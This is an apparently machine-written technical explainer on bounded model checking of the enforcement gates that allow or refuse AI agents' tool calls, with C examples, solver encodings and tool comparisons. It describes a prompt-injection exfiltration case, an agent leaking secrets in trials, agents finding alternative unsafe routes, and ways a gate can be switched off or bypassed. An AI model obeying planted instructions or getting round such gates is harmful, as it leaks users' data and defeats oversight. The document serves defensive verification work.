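# Bounded model checking of the code that enforces security limits on AI agents

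## What is an agent's enforcement code, and which of its security properties can be checked?

Bounded model checking looks for errors in a system by searching all of its possible runs, up to a fixed length, for one that breaks a stated requirement. Engineers use model checking most often on hardware designs, and also on software such as device drivers and communication protocols. A more recent target is the software that limits what an AI agent can do.

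An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool (such as send_email) and supply its arguments (such as a recipient and a message body). The gate is the enforcement code that receives each tool call and allows or refuses it before the tool runs.

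Some developers write their gates by hand and others generate them. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), for instance, presents a system that compiles a company's policy documents into guard code that runs before each of the agent's actions. Either way, the gate is a program with variables, branches and possibly bugs, and engineers can check it much as they would any other program.

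### One tool call, from the model to the tool

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a gate needs a memory. A user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor, in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document and then a sensitive internal file, and the model produces a call to send_email with an external recipient. The tool's name is not enough to determine whether this call is dangerous, because the same kind of call would be harmless if the agent had read only public material.

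FORGE, the gate that Palumbo and colleagues built, halts the call before it has any outside effect. The gate identifies the message in which the model issued the call and waits until its record of events has caught up with that message. Then it assembles the facts that its rules need: the tool and its arguments, the authenticated identity behind the request, and the earlier events that may have influenced the call. The rules, written in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases, derive a verdict from these facts. A denial overrides any permission, and a default applies if the rules produce neither. If the call is allowed, it goes on to the email service. Otherwise it never runs, and the agent receives an explanation, after which the model may try something else. Here the gate refuses the email because the call's history includes both untrusted text and secret data.

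A session is the sequence of tool calls and results over which the gate keeps its state. That state depends on the gate's job. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, calls and results, and its rules pass labels such as "untrusted" and "sensitive" along the graph's links. In a retail setting, its rules also track the original payment method for an order. Other gates store approvals, the remainder of a quota, or a count of the calls they have blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a counter in the company's programming agent, which goes back to asking the user to approve actions after three blocked calls in a row or twenty in a session.

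The Claude Code gate also mixes two kinds of decision. According to Anthropic's configuration reference, fixed rules that deny a call or require asking the user apply first, and a machine-learning classifier then evaluates the remaining calls. The evidence about the classifier is statistical. In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6 percent. A model checker can do little to show whether the classifier's decisions are good, but it is well suited to checking the fixed code around the classifier, and it can treat the classifier's answer as an input that could be either "allow" or "block".

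### The reference monitor

The idea of a gate that checks every request is over fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a problem facing the United States Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of those users might be hostile, and they could write and run their own programs. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do.

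Anderson required the mechanism that carries out the check to be tamper-proof, to always be invoked, and to be small enough that one can be sure its analysis and testing are complete. The report compared an operating system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, with these requirements. Much of GCOS III ran in a mode that suspended the hardware's memory checks, so the mechanism was not always invoked. The system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

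All three demands carry over to agents. An agent that can write to the gate's configuration file, or to the memory that holds its counters, can switch the gate off. An agent with a general command shell may be able to send data without using the email tool. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the facts that reach the rules describe the session accurately. They also exclude policies that would let the agent alter the policy or the monitor's process.

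The requirement that the mechanism be small is the one that leads to model checking. Anderson had a low opinion of the alternative, hiring a team of experts to try to break in. A successful break-in reveals a flaw, but a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown because the outcome depends so heavily on who was on the team. Making the mechanism small enough to analyze exhaustively can avoid this uncertainty.

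### The model as an arbitrary caller

Nobody can currently specify what a large language model will do on every input, so a check of the gate treats the model as a source of arbitrary calls, in any order and with any arguments. Anderson similarly assumed that a hostile user could run any program. Palumbo and colleagues take the same approach, making no assumption about why an agent attempts an action.

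The researchers told an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, not to leak data, then gave it a document with a planted instruction. The agent sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the gate in place, no trial ended in a leak. Five trials with one small model cannot yield a reliable failure rate, but they show that an instruction in the prompt cannot be relied on to prevent leaks.

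A result about an arbitrary caller still holds when the model changes, because it doesn't depend on which model makes the calls. However, the checker may report a sequence of calls that no existing model would produce. A clean result applies only to the gate and is no evidence that the agent is honest or finishes its work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports one case in which blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 percent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. That finding comes from a single study and has yet to be replicated, but the distinction between blocking an action and achieving a safe outcome doesn't depend on it.

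### States, runs and safety properties

To check a gate, one has to describe it as a system that moves between states. A state is all the values the gate stores at one moment. In a transition, the gate receives an input, gives a verdict if the input is a tool call, and updates its stored values. A run is a sequence of transitions starting from the initial state.

An invented example is a small gate for a customer-service agent that can send messages and make payments. The gate stores whether the user has approved sending, whether a payment has gone through, and how many calls it has refused. The user's approval reaches the gate through a channel the model cannot use. One run might go as follows.

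| Input | Verdict | Approved | Paid | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | no | no | 0 |
| send | refused | no | no | 1 |
| user approves | | yes | no | 1 |
| send | allowed | yes | no | 1 |
| pay | allowed | yes | yes | 1 |
| pay | refused | yes | yes | 2 |
| pay | refused | yes | yes | 3 |

From here on the gate should refuse everything, including a send that it would have allowed a moment earlier.

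A safety property is a requirement whose every violation shows up in some finite run. More exactly, if a run violates the property, then there is a number i such that no continuation of the run's first i steps can satisfy it. The harm has happened by step i and nothing afterwards can undo it. Three plain requirements on the example gate take this form:

- *No send without approval.* If step i is an allowed send, then some step before i is an approval. The shortest conceivable violation is a single step, an allowed send at the very start.
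- *At most one payment.* No run contains two allowed payments. A violation needs at least two steps.
- *Locked after three refusals.* If the gate has refused three calls before step i, then step i is not an allowed call. A violation needs at least four steps, three refusals and then a call that goes through.

Writing the requirements this way forces some decisions that the plain wording leaves open, and a checker will test whichever version it is given. The first property lets one approval cover every later send in the session, which may be more permissive than the user intended. The second counts payments that the gate allowed, though the payment tool might still fail afterward. The third counts refusals over the whole session, though a designer could instead count consecutive refusals.

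Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a rule about sending messages captures the intended requirement only if its definition of "send" covers every way the system can send one, including some that may be deep inside the system. For an agent with a dozen tools, listing all of these ways can be harder than writing the rule.

### Why a run-time monitor can enforce only safety properties

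Schneider also gave the standard account of what such a gate can achieve. He considered mechanisms, such as firewalls and reference monitors, that observe a system's steps as they happen and stop the system when it is about to break a policy.

Such a monitor can base its decisions only on the run so far. It has to judge each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs that the system might have produced. This rules out exact enforcement of confidentiality in the strict sense, which depends on such comparisons. The monitor also has to reject an unacceptable partial run at once, even if some continuation would put it right, because the system might stop before getting there. Finally, if the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets all of these conditions is a safety property.

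One of Schneider's examples resembles the vendor document case. The policy forbids sending any message after reading a file, and a monitor for it needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The first state permits every step, and a file read moves the monitor to the second, which has no permitted transition for a send. In another example, a monitor can prevent a seller from doing anything except deliver the service once the customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver, since the seller may simply stop. A guarantee that something good will eventually happen is a liveness property, and no finite run violates it.

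Not every safety property can be enforced by a monitor. "No user waits longer than a set number of seconds" is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it because a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Monitors that can insert their own actions or suppress the system's can also enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Neither complication matters much for the example gate. All three of its requirements are rules about what may happen given what has already happened, and Basin et al. (2012) place such history-based access control within the class that Schneider described.

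Removing runs never violates a safety property, so a gate that refuses every call satisfies all three requirements. Schneider noted this extreme case. A safety check therefore needs a companion test that the gate still lets legitimate work through.

These properties are both enforceable and suitable for checking in advance because any violation is a finite run. A search through finite runs can in principle find a violation and print it call by call for an engineer to replay.

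### A solver inside the gate and a solver that checks the gate

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over integers, bit-vectors, arrays and similar objects can be made true. It returns SAT if a solution exists and UNSAT if none does. Work on agent security uses solvers in two different roles, which are easy to confuse because the software may be the same.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, put the solver Z3 inside the gate. They tested it on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy document. Before the test, they translated the policy into logical constraints. When the agent plans a tool call that the policy restricts, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the dialogue, such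 as the time of a booking, and Z3 checks whether the facts, call and policy are consistent. The gate allows the call if Z3 returns SAT and blocks it if Z3 returns UNSAT, in which case the agent may revise its plan up to three times.

The solver cut the share of the agent's write calls (those that change a booking or other record) that were invalid from about half to 29 percent, though the agent also made fewer correct write calls. Overall task success rose slightly. This is an improvement but falls short of a guarantee, and errors can enter in at least two places. The language model may extract a fact wrongly, and the translation may be too loose. One automatically generated version allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but never prohibited later ones, so the solver approved calls that broke the policy. Z3 only has to find some assignment that satisfies the constraints, so where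 they leave a value open, it may pick one that makes the call allowed. Winston and colleagues repaired such gaps by hand.

A solver in this role checks one live call against one set of facts. A solver can also check the gate's own code before any agent uses it, and the question then covers every call that could arrive. The formula in that case usually describes a violation, which reverses the meaning of the answers. SAT means the solver has found a way past the gate, and UNSAT means no such way exists among the runs the formula covers.

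Other methods check in advance without searching runs. Palumbo and colleagues note that one can analyse Datalog rules before deployment for contradictions, or for the conditions under which they would block a sensitive action, although this analysis is not always complete for recursive rules. *interwhen* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model writes a specification from the policy, then writes a checker in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and a proof that the checker is consistent with the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches the policy.

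Much of the difficulty in checking a gate with memory comes from the sequence of calls. Dantas and colleagues found that run-time monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing limits on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. If the code that updates the example gate's refusal count had a fault, a solver inside the gate would check each call correctly against the wrong count, and its answers would not reveal the fault. Bounded model checking can expose the fault because it translates both the updating code and the verdict into a formula, then searches for a sequence of calls that ends in a violation.

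## How does a bounded model checker turn the gate into a question for a solver?

Bounded model checking began as a way to check hardware designs. Model checkers of the 1990s stored the states a design could reach in binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a compact representation of logical expressions, but for some circuits the diagrams outgrew the computer's memory. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) replaced the diagrams with a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some run of a fixed length k is a counterexample. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that satisfy a formula, then looks for that solution.

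Biere and colleagues tested bounded model checking on circuits that BDDs handle poorly, so their comparison favours it, but the gap was large. On a 16-bit multiplier, the stronger of two BDD-based checkers used more than a gigabyte of memory at the ninth output bit. With one of the SAT solvers, bounded model checking checked all 16 bits in under 18 minutes, using at most 5 megabytes.

### The formula

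Let s0, s1, …, sk be k + 1 states of the system. I(s) is true if s is an initial state, T(s, s′) is true if one step can lead from s to s′, and P(s) is true if the safety property holds in s. Reading ∧ as "and", ∨ as "or" and ¬ as "not", the formula for a safety property is:

```
I(s0)
∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ T(s1, s2) ∧ … ∧ T(sk−1, sk)
∧ ( ¬P(s0) ∨ ¬P(s1) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sk) )
```

The first two lines require the states to form a run of the system from its start, and the last line requires the property to fail in at least one of those states. A solution therefore gives values for every state in a run that violates the property. If the solver returns UNSAT, no run violates the property within k steps.

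The 1999 method also covers liveness properties, whose counterexamples never end. For these, but not for safety properties, the formula must also require the last state to lead back to an earlier one, so that a finite sequence of states can represent an endless loop.

Biere and colleagues start with k = 0 and raise it by one each time the solver returns UNSAT. The first counterexample they find is therefore as short as possible, which makes it easier to read. For a gate, the natural step is one tool call, so k is the number of calls.

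### A gate with an 8-bit counter

A small constructed gate shows how this works. It keeps only one rule from the customer-service gate described earlier, which locks the session after three refusals. All the results for it below were calculated by hand, not by running a tool.

Each call that reaches the gate is either forbidden or clean. A forbidden call is one that some other rule rejects, such as a payment to a blocked account, and the gate always refuses it. The gate also refuses clean calls once its refusal counter, d, is at least 3. The counter is an 8-bit unsigned integer, which can hold values from 0 to 255, and adding one to 255 gives 0. In the programming language C:

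```c
uint8_t d = 0;        /* refusals, as the gate stores them    */
uint8_t h = 0;        /* refusals up to 3, for the check only */

bool gate(bool forbidden) {
    bool refuse = forbidden || d >= 3;
    if (refuse) {
        d = d + 1;                /* 255 + 1 gives 0 */
        if (h < 3) h = h + 1;
    }
    return !refuse;               /* true lets the call through */
}
```

The deployed gate doesn't need the variable h, but the check does, because d can't be used to verify its own accuracy. Like d, h rises with every refusal, but it stops at 3 and so never wraps.

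The property P is that if h is 3, then d is at least 3. As long as P holds, a gate that has refused three calls will also refuse the next one, whether that call is forbidden or clean. If P fails, the gate has refused at least three calls but its counter is at 0, 1 or 2, and the next clean call goes through.

### Two calls, then a hundred

For k = 2, let f0 and f1 record whether each call is forbidden, and r0 and r1 whether the gate refuses it. The formula joins these lines with "and":

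```
d0 = 0
h0 = 0

r0 = (f0 ∨ d0 ≥ 3)
d1 = (if r0 then d0 + 1 else d0)
h1 = (if r0 ∧ h0 < 3 then h0 + 1 else h0)

r1 = (f1 ∨ d1 ≥ 3)
d2 = (if r1 then d1 + 1 else d1)
h2 = (if r1 ∧ h1 < 3 then h1 + 1 else h1)

(h0 = 3 ∧ d0 < 3) ∨ (h1 = 3 ∧ d1 < 3) ∨ (h2 = 3 ∧ d2 < 3)
```

The formula leaves f0 and f1 unrestricted to represent an arbitrary caller. The solver can choose any sequence of forbidden and clean calls, and that choice determines all the other values. With two calls there are only four sequences, and none of them brings h above 2. Every bracket in the last line requires h to be 3, so the formula is UNSAT.

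With 100 calls there are 2^100 sequences, or about 1.3 × 10^30, which is too many to test one by one, but the answer is easy to work out by hand. A session of 100 calls contains at most 100 refusals, and d wraps around only after 256, so d always equals the number of refusals so far. Whenever h is 3, the gate has refused at least three calls, so d is at least 3 and P holds. The formula is therefore UNSAT at k = 100 and at every smaller bound.

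A change to the code shows what SAT looks like. Suppose a developer decides to count refusals in a row, and adds a line that sets d back to 0 whenever the gate allows a call. The formula stays UNSAT through k = 3 and becomes SAT at k = 4. One solution is:

| Call | Verdict | d | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0 |
| forbidden | refused | 1 | 1 |
| forbidden | refused | 2 | 2 |
| clean | allowed | 0 | 2 |
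| forbidden | refused | 1 | 3 |

After the fourth call, the gate has refused three times but its counter reads 1. Of the 16 possible sequences of four calls, only two lead to a violation (in the other, the clean call comes second). The counterexample shows that the code does not satisfy the stated property, but whether this is a bug depends on which rule the developer meant to enforce.

### The harness

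A code-level checker derives these formulas automatically from the source code and a harness, which is a small program that calls the code and specifies the property to check. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) illustrates this with a harness for a function that adds one to a number. The harness creates an arbitrary input, restricts it to values below 100, calls the function, and asserts that the result is the input plus one.

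A proof harness looks much like a unit test, and some engineers call the practice "unit proofing". A unit test runs the code on values that the programmer picked. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library* (2025) explains that a proof harness leaves the inputs unspecified, so the result covers every value of the input's type.

A harness for the example gate could read:

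```c
int main(void) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 100; i++) {
        gate(nondet_bool());
        assert(h < 3 || d >= 3);
    }
}
```

The function nondet_bool has no body, and the checker lets it return either true or false on each call. The loop extends the check from a single call to a session. The assertion is P, written with "or" because h never exceeds 3.

A real gate would have more inputs, such as the tool number, the recipient of a message, or the verdict of a machine-learning classifier. The harness can leave all of them arbitrary, then use an assumption to exclude values that cannot occur. If the agent has a dozen tools numbered from 0, the assumption that the tool number is below 12 discards every run in which it is 12 or higher. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, warn that an assumption affects only the assertions after it. An assertion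 placed one line earlier can still fail on the excluded values.

### From source code to equations

Kroening and colleagues describe how CBMC, their checker for C, turns a harness into a formula. It first translates the program into a simpler form in which every loop and branch becomes a conditional jump. Then it unrolls the loops, replacing the harness's loop with nested copies of its body. Each copy contains a copy of the gate and sits inside an "if" that tests whether the loop would still be running.

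The harness needs an unrolling limit of 101, even though it makes only 100 calls, because the program tests the condition i < 100 once more before leaving the loop. CBMC can often work out the limit itself. When the number of iterations depends on the data, the user has to supply the limit, and CBMC can optionally check whether it is too low.

The unrolled program still isn't a formula. As an instruction, d = d + 1 is ordinary, but as an equation it has no solution. CBMC therefore rewrites the program in single-assignment form, in which each assignment creates a new version of the variable. The first call's effect on the counter becomes:

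```
refuse#1 = forbidden#1 || d#0 >= 3
d#1      = d#0 + 1
d#2      = refuse#1 ? d#1 : d#0
```

The last line selects the new value if the gate refused the call and the old value if it didn't. The variable d#2 corresponds to d1 in the handwritten formula. The program is now a set of equations that must all hold at once, with no order of execution.

Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, a paper on a checker for the programming language Rust, write the finished formula as

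```
SSA(Pk) ∧ ( ¬φ1 ∨ ¬φ2 ∨ … )
```

where SSA(Pk) stands for the equations of the program unrolled k times and each φ is an assertion. This has the same structure as the 1999 formula. The equations take the place of the initial condition and the copies of the transition relation, and the negated assertions take the place of the line in which P fails somewhere. Besides the user's assertions, the tools can add their own, for example that every array index is within bounds and that nothing divides by zero. If the solver returns SAT, the checker translates the solution back into a list of assignments, with the line of source code for each.

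### How the formula grows

For the example gate, the formula grows in proportion to the number of calls. Gates that contain their own loops take more computation to check. If a function has a loop of up to N iterations and the program calls it K times, the checker has to process N × K copies of the loop's body. A gate that compares each recipient with a list of 20 blocked addresses would produce 200 copies over a session of ten calls. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checker ESBMC failed to finish a synthetic benchmark of that size within 120 seconds.

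The remedy is to give the function a contract, which consists of a condition on its inputs, a condition on its results, and a list of the variables it may change. ESBMC checks the function's code against the contract once. It then replaces the function at each call with a stub that may return anything the contract permits, so the loop doesn't appear in the calling code. With N and K both at 10, this cut the time from 42.0 to 1.8 seconds.

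Replacing the function with the stub doesn't make the checker miss any violation that it would have found by unrolling the code, because the stub can do everything that the function does within the bound. But if the contract allows behavior that the function never produces, the checker may report a violation that cannot happen.

### Why the checker needs bit-vectors

An SMT solver can treat d as either a mathematical integer or a bit-vector, a fixed-length row of bits. This choice determines whether a check of the example gate can find its fault.

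If the formula treats d as a mathematical integer, d has no upper limit and always equals the number of refusals. P then holds after any number of calls, so the formula is UNSAT for every k. That answer is correct for the formula, but the formula doesn't describe the C program.

If d is an 8-bit vector, adding one to 11111111 gives the nine-bit value 100000000, and only the lower eight bits are kept. A refusal when d is 255 and h is 3 therefore resets d to 0 but leaves h at 3, which violates P. The formula now contains this fault, but the solver can find it only if k allows a long enough run. At k = 100 both encodings give UNSAT, so you can't tell from the result which one the checker used.

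The formula also has to interpret the bits as the program does. The pattern 10000000 means 128 in an unsigned 8-bit integer and −128 in a signed one. If the developer had declared d as a signed 8-bit integer, with common compilers the counter would turn negative at the 128th refusal and the gate would unlock.

Kroening and colleagues give a similar example, a function that computes absolute values. It returns x if x is zero or more and −x otherwise, which is right for every mathematical integer. But a 32-bit signed integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart. With its overflow check switched on, CBMC turned the function into a formula with 221 variables. The solver took about 4 milliseconds to find the one bad input among more than four billion.

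Bit-vectors don't always model a program's integers accurately. Python's built-in integers grow as needed, so a Python version of the example gate wouldn't wrap unless it kept the counter somewhere with a fixed width, such as a database column. A translator can also represent wraparound with mathematical integers if it takes the remainder after division by 256 at every operation that could overflow.

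### How the solver finds an answer

CBMC normally breaks the whole formula down into single bits and passes it to a SAT solver. Adding one to d becomes a set of rules about eight true/false variables. The lowest bit always flips, and each higher bit flips exactly when all the bits below it are 1. When d is 11111111, every bit flips and the result is 00000000. The formula has no ninth bit, so wraparound needs no separate rule.

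The SAT solver receives these rules as a long list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of a few simple statements to be true. It picks a value for some variable and works out which values the clauses then force on other variables. If this leads to a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and undoes some of its choices. One such clause can eliminate a huge number of call sequences, so the solver doesn't need to check all 2^100 of them.

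SMT solvers can also reason about numbers directly. In the usual design, DPLL(T), a SAT search handles the "and", "or" and "not" of the formula, and a separate theory solver checks whether the arithmetic statements the search selects can all be true together. In the example gate with k = 3 and d as a mathematical integer, only the last state can violate P, because h cannot reach 3 any sooner.

The SAT search might first try a run in which the gate refuses all three calls. This selects the statements d1 = d0 + 1, d2 = d1 + 1 and d3 = d2 + 1. Since d0 is 0, the theory solver derives d3 = 3, which contradicts the requirement that d3 < 3. It returns the conflicting statements, and the search adds a clause that excludes this combination. Next the search might try a run in which the gate allows the third call. Then h3 is 2, but a violation requires 3. Every other combination fails in the same way,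 and once the clauses have excluded them all, the solver returns UNSAT.

The solver may return UNKNOWN for kinds of arithmetic that have no procedure that always reaches an answer. For formulas over fixed-width bit-vectors, it can always reach an answer in principle because the number of possible values is finite, but it may take too long. The bound alone is a poor guide to how long a check will take. Delmas and colleagues tried to check a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. Its loop runs at most 93 times, fewer than the 100 calls in the gate's harness, yet the check did not finish within an hour. Each pass through the loop takes the remainder of one 64-bit number divided by another, which is far harder to encode than adding one to a counter.

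### CBMC, ESBMC and Kani

CBMC, the oldest of the three tools, accepts C and C++. It unrolls each loop to a fixed limit from the start, whereas the 1999 method raises the bound step by step. It breaks formulas down to bits by default but can use SMT solvers instead. Its developers list memory safety and floating-point arithmetic among its strengths, and limited support for unbounded verification as its weakness.

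ESBMC began in 2008 as a fork of CBMC and was designed around SMT solvers. According to *ESBMC*, a survey of the tool's history by Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), it chooses among six solvers based on the kind of arithmetic in the program. It can also raise the bound in steps and reuse what the solver derived in earlier steps, which made some checks that needed deep unrolling more than three times as fast. Past a depth of about 500, however, the solver's memory use can become prohibitive. Cordeiro is the tool's lead developer and co-founded a company based on it, as the survey discloses. ESBMC has also been evaluated externally, coming fourth overall out of 30 in the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers.

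ESBMC's range of languages matters for agents because developers write many gates in Python. According to its project page, ESBMC handles languages including C, C++, Rust, Kotlin, Solidity and Python with type annotations. The page includes a short Python program that divides by one of its inputs. The program's only assertion is about the result of the division, but ESBMC checks for division by zero by default and reports an input that causes it.

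A team at Amazon Web Services develops Kani, which takes Rust code from the compiler partway through compilation and translates it into the form that CBMC uses. CBMC then unrolls the loops and builds the formula. Kani checks for arithmetic overflow by default, so in a direct Rust translation of the example gate it would report the addition that takes d past 255, if the bound were large enough to reach it. A Rust programmer would have to explicitly request the silent wraparound of the C version. Kani can also turn a counterexample into an ordinary Rust test for the developer to replay.

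Delmas and colleagues, who include Kani's developers, report that Kani found eleven bugs that existing tests had missed in four Rust projects. In an implementation of the network protocol QUIC, more than 16 million random test runs over ten minutes found no bugs, while Kani found a failing assertion in 20 seconds. The bug occurred only near the point where the encoding of a length grows from one byte to two, which random inputs rarely hit. Developers also run Kani routinely as they change their code. For example, a project to verify Rust's standard library checks over 16,000 harnesses at every change.

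One of these cases, the rate limiter in Firecracker, closely resembles an agent's gate. Firecracker isolates customers' workloads on some of Amazon's cloud services, and its rate limiter caps how much data each workload can read and write per second. Like a gate with a quota, the limiter stores a balance and has to refuse requests when the balance runs out. Its behaviour depends on the exact time of each request, which ordinary tests cannot control, so the harness replaced the system clock with a function returning arbitrary times that never go backward. Kani found a rounding error that let a workload exceed its limit by up to 0.01 percent.

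Kani assumes that the code runs one step at a time, without threads or asynchronous execution. This restriction matters for gates because an agent may issue several tool calls at once. If two refusals overlap in the example gate, both may read d as 1 and write back 2, so one refusal goes uncounted. CBMC and ESBMC can model threads, so they can look for such errors. To keep the search manageable, ESBMC limits how many times a run may switch between threads, so the bound applies to thread switches as well as loop iterations.

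## What exactly does "no counterexample through bound k" guarantee?

When a bounded model checker finds no counterexample through bound k, the guarantee is:

> In this encoding of the program, every run of at most k units that starts from these initial states and meets these assumptions satisfies this property.

Each part of the sentence limits the claim, and a summary that drops one of them usually claims too much.

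### Every run

Suppose a gate receives ten calls, each with a 64-bit argument such as an account number, and the harness leaves the arguments arbitrary. There are 2^640 possible sequences of arguments, and one UNSAT answer covers all of them. At a billion tests per second, trying every value of just the first argument would take about 585 years.

Testing can only sample such a space. *First steps*, a tutorial for the Rust checker Kani, includes a function that fails on only one value of its 32-bit input. A million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting that value.

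Tests can cover longer sequences of calls. The bounded check of the example gate stops at 100 calls, but a test can send the gate a thousand forbidden calls in a fraction of a second, well past the point where the 8-bit counter wraps around. A test also runs the compiled program with its real libraries, while the checker analyzes a translation of the source code. It makes sense to use both for a gate.

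### What k counts

For the example gate, k is the number of tool calls. But a code-level checker doesn't recognize tool calls, so its limits apply to features of the program. In the harness shown earlier, each pass through the loop makes one call, so a limit on that loop is also a limit on calls.

A real gate usually has several loops. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, part of CBMC's documentation, describes one option that sets the same limit for every loop and another that sets a separate limit for each. If the gate compares each recipient with a list of blocked addresses, the check has one limit for calls and another for addresses, so a report that gives only "k = 100" leaves out the limit for addresses.

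Recursive functions also need a limit, according to CBMC's *Loop unwinding*. If a gate uses recursion to read nested arguments, such as lists inside lists, the limit determines how deeply an attacker must nest an argument to put it outside the check.

According to ESBMC's *Concurrency and Context-Bounded Model Checking*, ESBMC doesn't limit thread switches by default, and any limit the user sets applies to each thread separately. A limit is useful because the number of possible orderings grows quickly. Two threads that perform ten operations each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Many concurrency bugs appear with only a few switches, but a clean result covers only the orderings within the limit. The lost refusal described earlier occurs only when there is a switch in the middle of an update, so a check that allowed no such switch would miss it.

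CBMC can also limit the number of instructions on a path. This limit controls the size of the formula more directly, but it is hard to convert into a number of calls because some calls take more instructions than others.

Other limits apply to the size of the data. If the harness stores each email address in a 64-byte buffer, the check doesn't cover longer addresses. A loop limit can also restrict string length, since a loop that reads one character per iteration can only finish reading strings that fit within its limit. Tools have built-in limits too. JBMC, CBMC's counterpart for Java, has a default maximum length for input arrays of unknown size, according to the CProver manual. Kani's *Soundness* warns that by default the tool can distinguish only 65,536 objects in memory, and may incorrectly model a program that allocates more.

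### Three iterations and a list of four

A made-up example shows why these limits matter. A function decides whether an email may go out by counting the blocked recipients. It stores the count in two bits, so the count can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

```c
bool may_send(const bool *blocked, unsigned n) {
    unsigned count = 0;
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (blocked[i])
            count = (count + 1) % 4;   /* 3 + 1 gives 0 */
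    return count == 0;                 /* true lets the email through */
}
```

The property is that no email with a blocked recipient goes out. If the check covers at most three iterations, the list has at most three recipients, so the count is always right and the answer is UNSAT. But with four blocked recipients, the count returns to 0 and the email goes out. The three-iteration formula has no fourth pass through the loop, so it would have been UNSAT whether or not the function handled longer lists correctly.

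The *ANSI-C Bounded Model Checker User Manual* (Clarke and Kroening, 2003) gives a similar example. Its program repeatedly tries to take a lock and then release it. At the end of each pass, the program subtracts one from an unsigned counter, even if it didn't get the lock. If the counter is 0, it wraps around to the largest possible value, and on the next pass the program can release a lock it doesn't hold. CBMC finds no error with a bound of one, but it finds this error with a bound of two.

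### "At length k" and "through length k"

The formula in the previous section has a solution if the property fails in any of the states s0 to sk, so it covers every counterexample of depth k or less. *Verifying Multi-threaded Software using SMT-based Context-Bounded Model Checking* (Cordeiro and Fischer, 2011) uses the same form. A narrower formula would require the property to fail in the last state, sk. If that formula is UNSAT, there is no violation at length k, but there may be a shorter one.

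Suppose a gate's rules finish loading only after its first call. The gate allows that call even if it is forbidden, and handles every later call correctly. With k = 10, the narrower check tests only the tenth call and returns UNSAT, while a check through length 10 finds the violation at the first call. The narrower check can also miss a violation that ends the session before call k, because no run containing that violation reaches length k.

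One remedy is to run the narrower check at every length from 0 to k, since together these checks cover all the shorter runs. Starting at 10, or going up in steps of five, leaves some lengths unchecked.

In a code-level harness, the difference can depend on the position of one line. The example gate's harness has its assertion inside the loop, so the checker tests it after every call. If a developer moved the assertion below the loop, the checker would test it only once, after exactly 100 calls.

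### Unwinding assertions

When a loop could run past its limit, the checker can drop the longer runs. A slide in DePaul University's *CBMC Algorithm* shows a loop that CBMC has unrolled three times. After the third copy, the code tests whether the loop would continue and, if so, adds an assumption that is always false. No run can satisfy that assumption, so the check excludes every run that needs a fourth iteration, with no warning in the formula's answer.

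An unwinding assertion goes in the same place and requires the loop's condition to be false at that point. If some input would make the loop run again, the assertion fails and the checker reports that the limit is too low. With a three-iteration limit and lists of any length, the check of may_send passes without unwinding assertions and fails with them.

The developer could remove that failure by adding an assumption that n is at most 3. Every assertion would then pass, and the result would be correct for lists of up to three recipients. But the code would still contain the error at four recipients, and the limit would now be in the harness instead of the tool's settings.

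A third CBMC option lets a run leave the loop early and continue as if the loop had finished. This can produce counterexamples that cannot happen in the real program. In may_send, for example, the checker could choose ten recipients of whom only the eighth is blocked. After three iterations the count is still 0, so the email appears to go through, but the real function would reach the eighth recipient and refuse.

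If all the unwinding assertions pass, the check covers every execution of the harness. For some functions, this means the result no longer depends on a loop bound. Clarke and Kroening's manual includes a binary search of a 16-element array, for which an unwinding limit of 5 is enough for any search value. With any lower limit, CBMC produces an input that needs more iterations.

The harness for the example gate is different because it stops after 100 calls. With an unwinding limit of 101, its unwinding assertion passes, but the result doesn't cover a session of 101 calls because the harness never runs one. If the harness instead chose arbitrarily after each call whether to continue the session, the unwinding assertion would fail at every limit, since a session could always contain one more call. A finite bound can still be enough for sessions of every length, but showing this requires a separate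 argument about a completeness threshold.

### What the tools do by default

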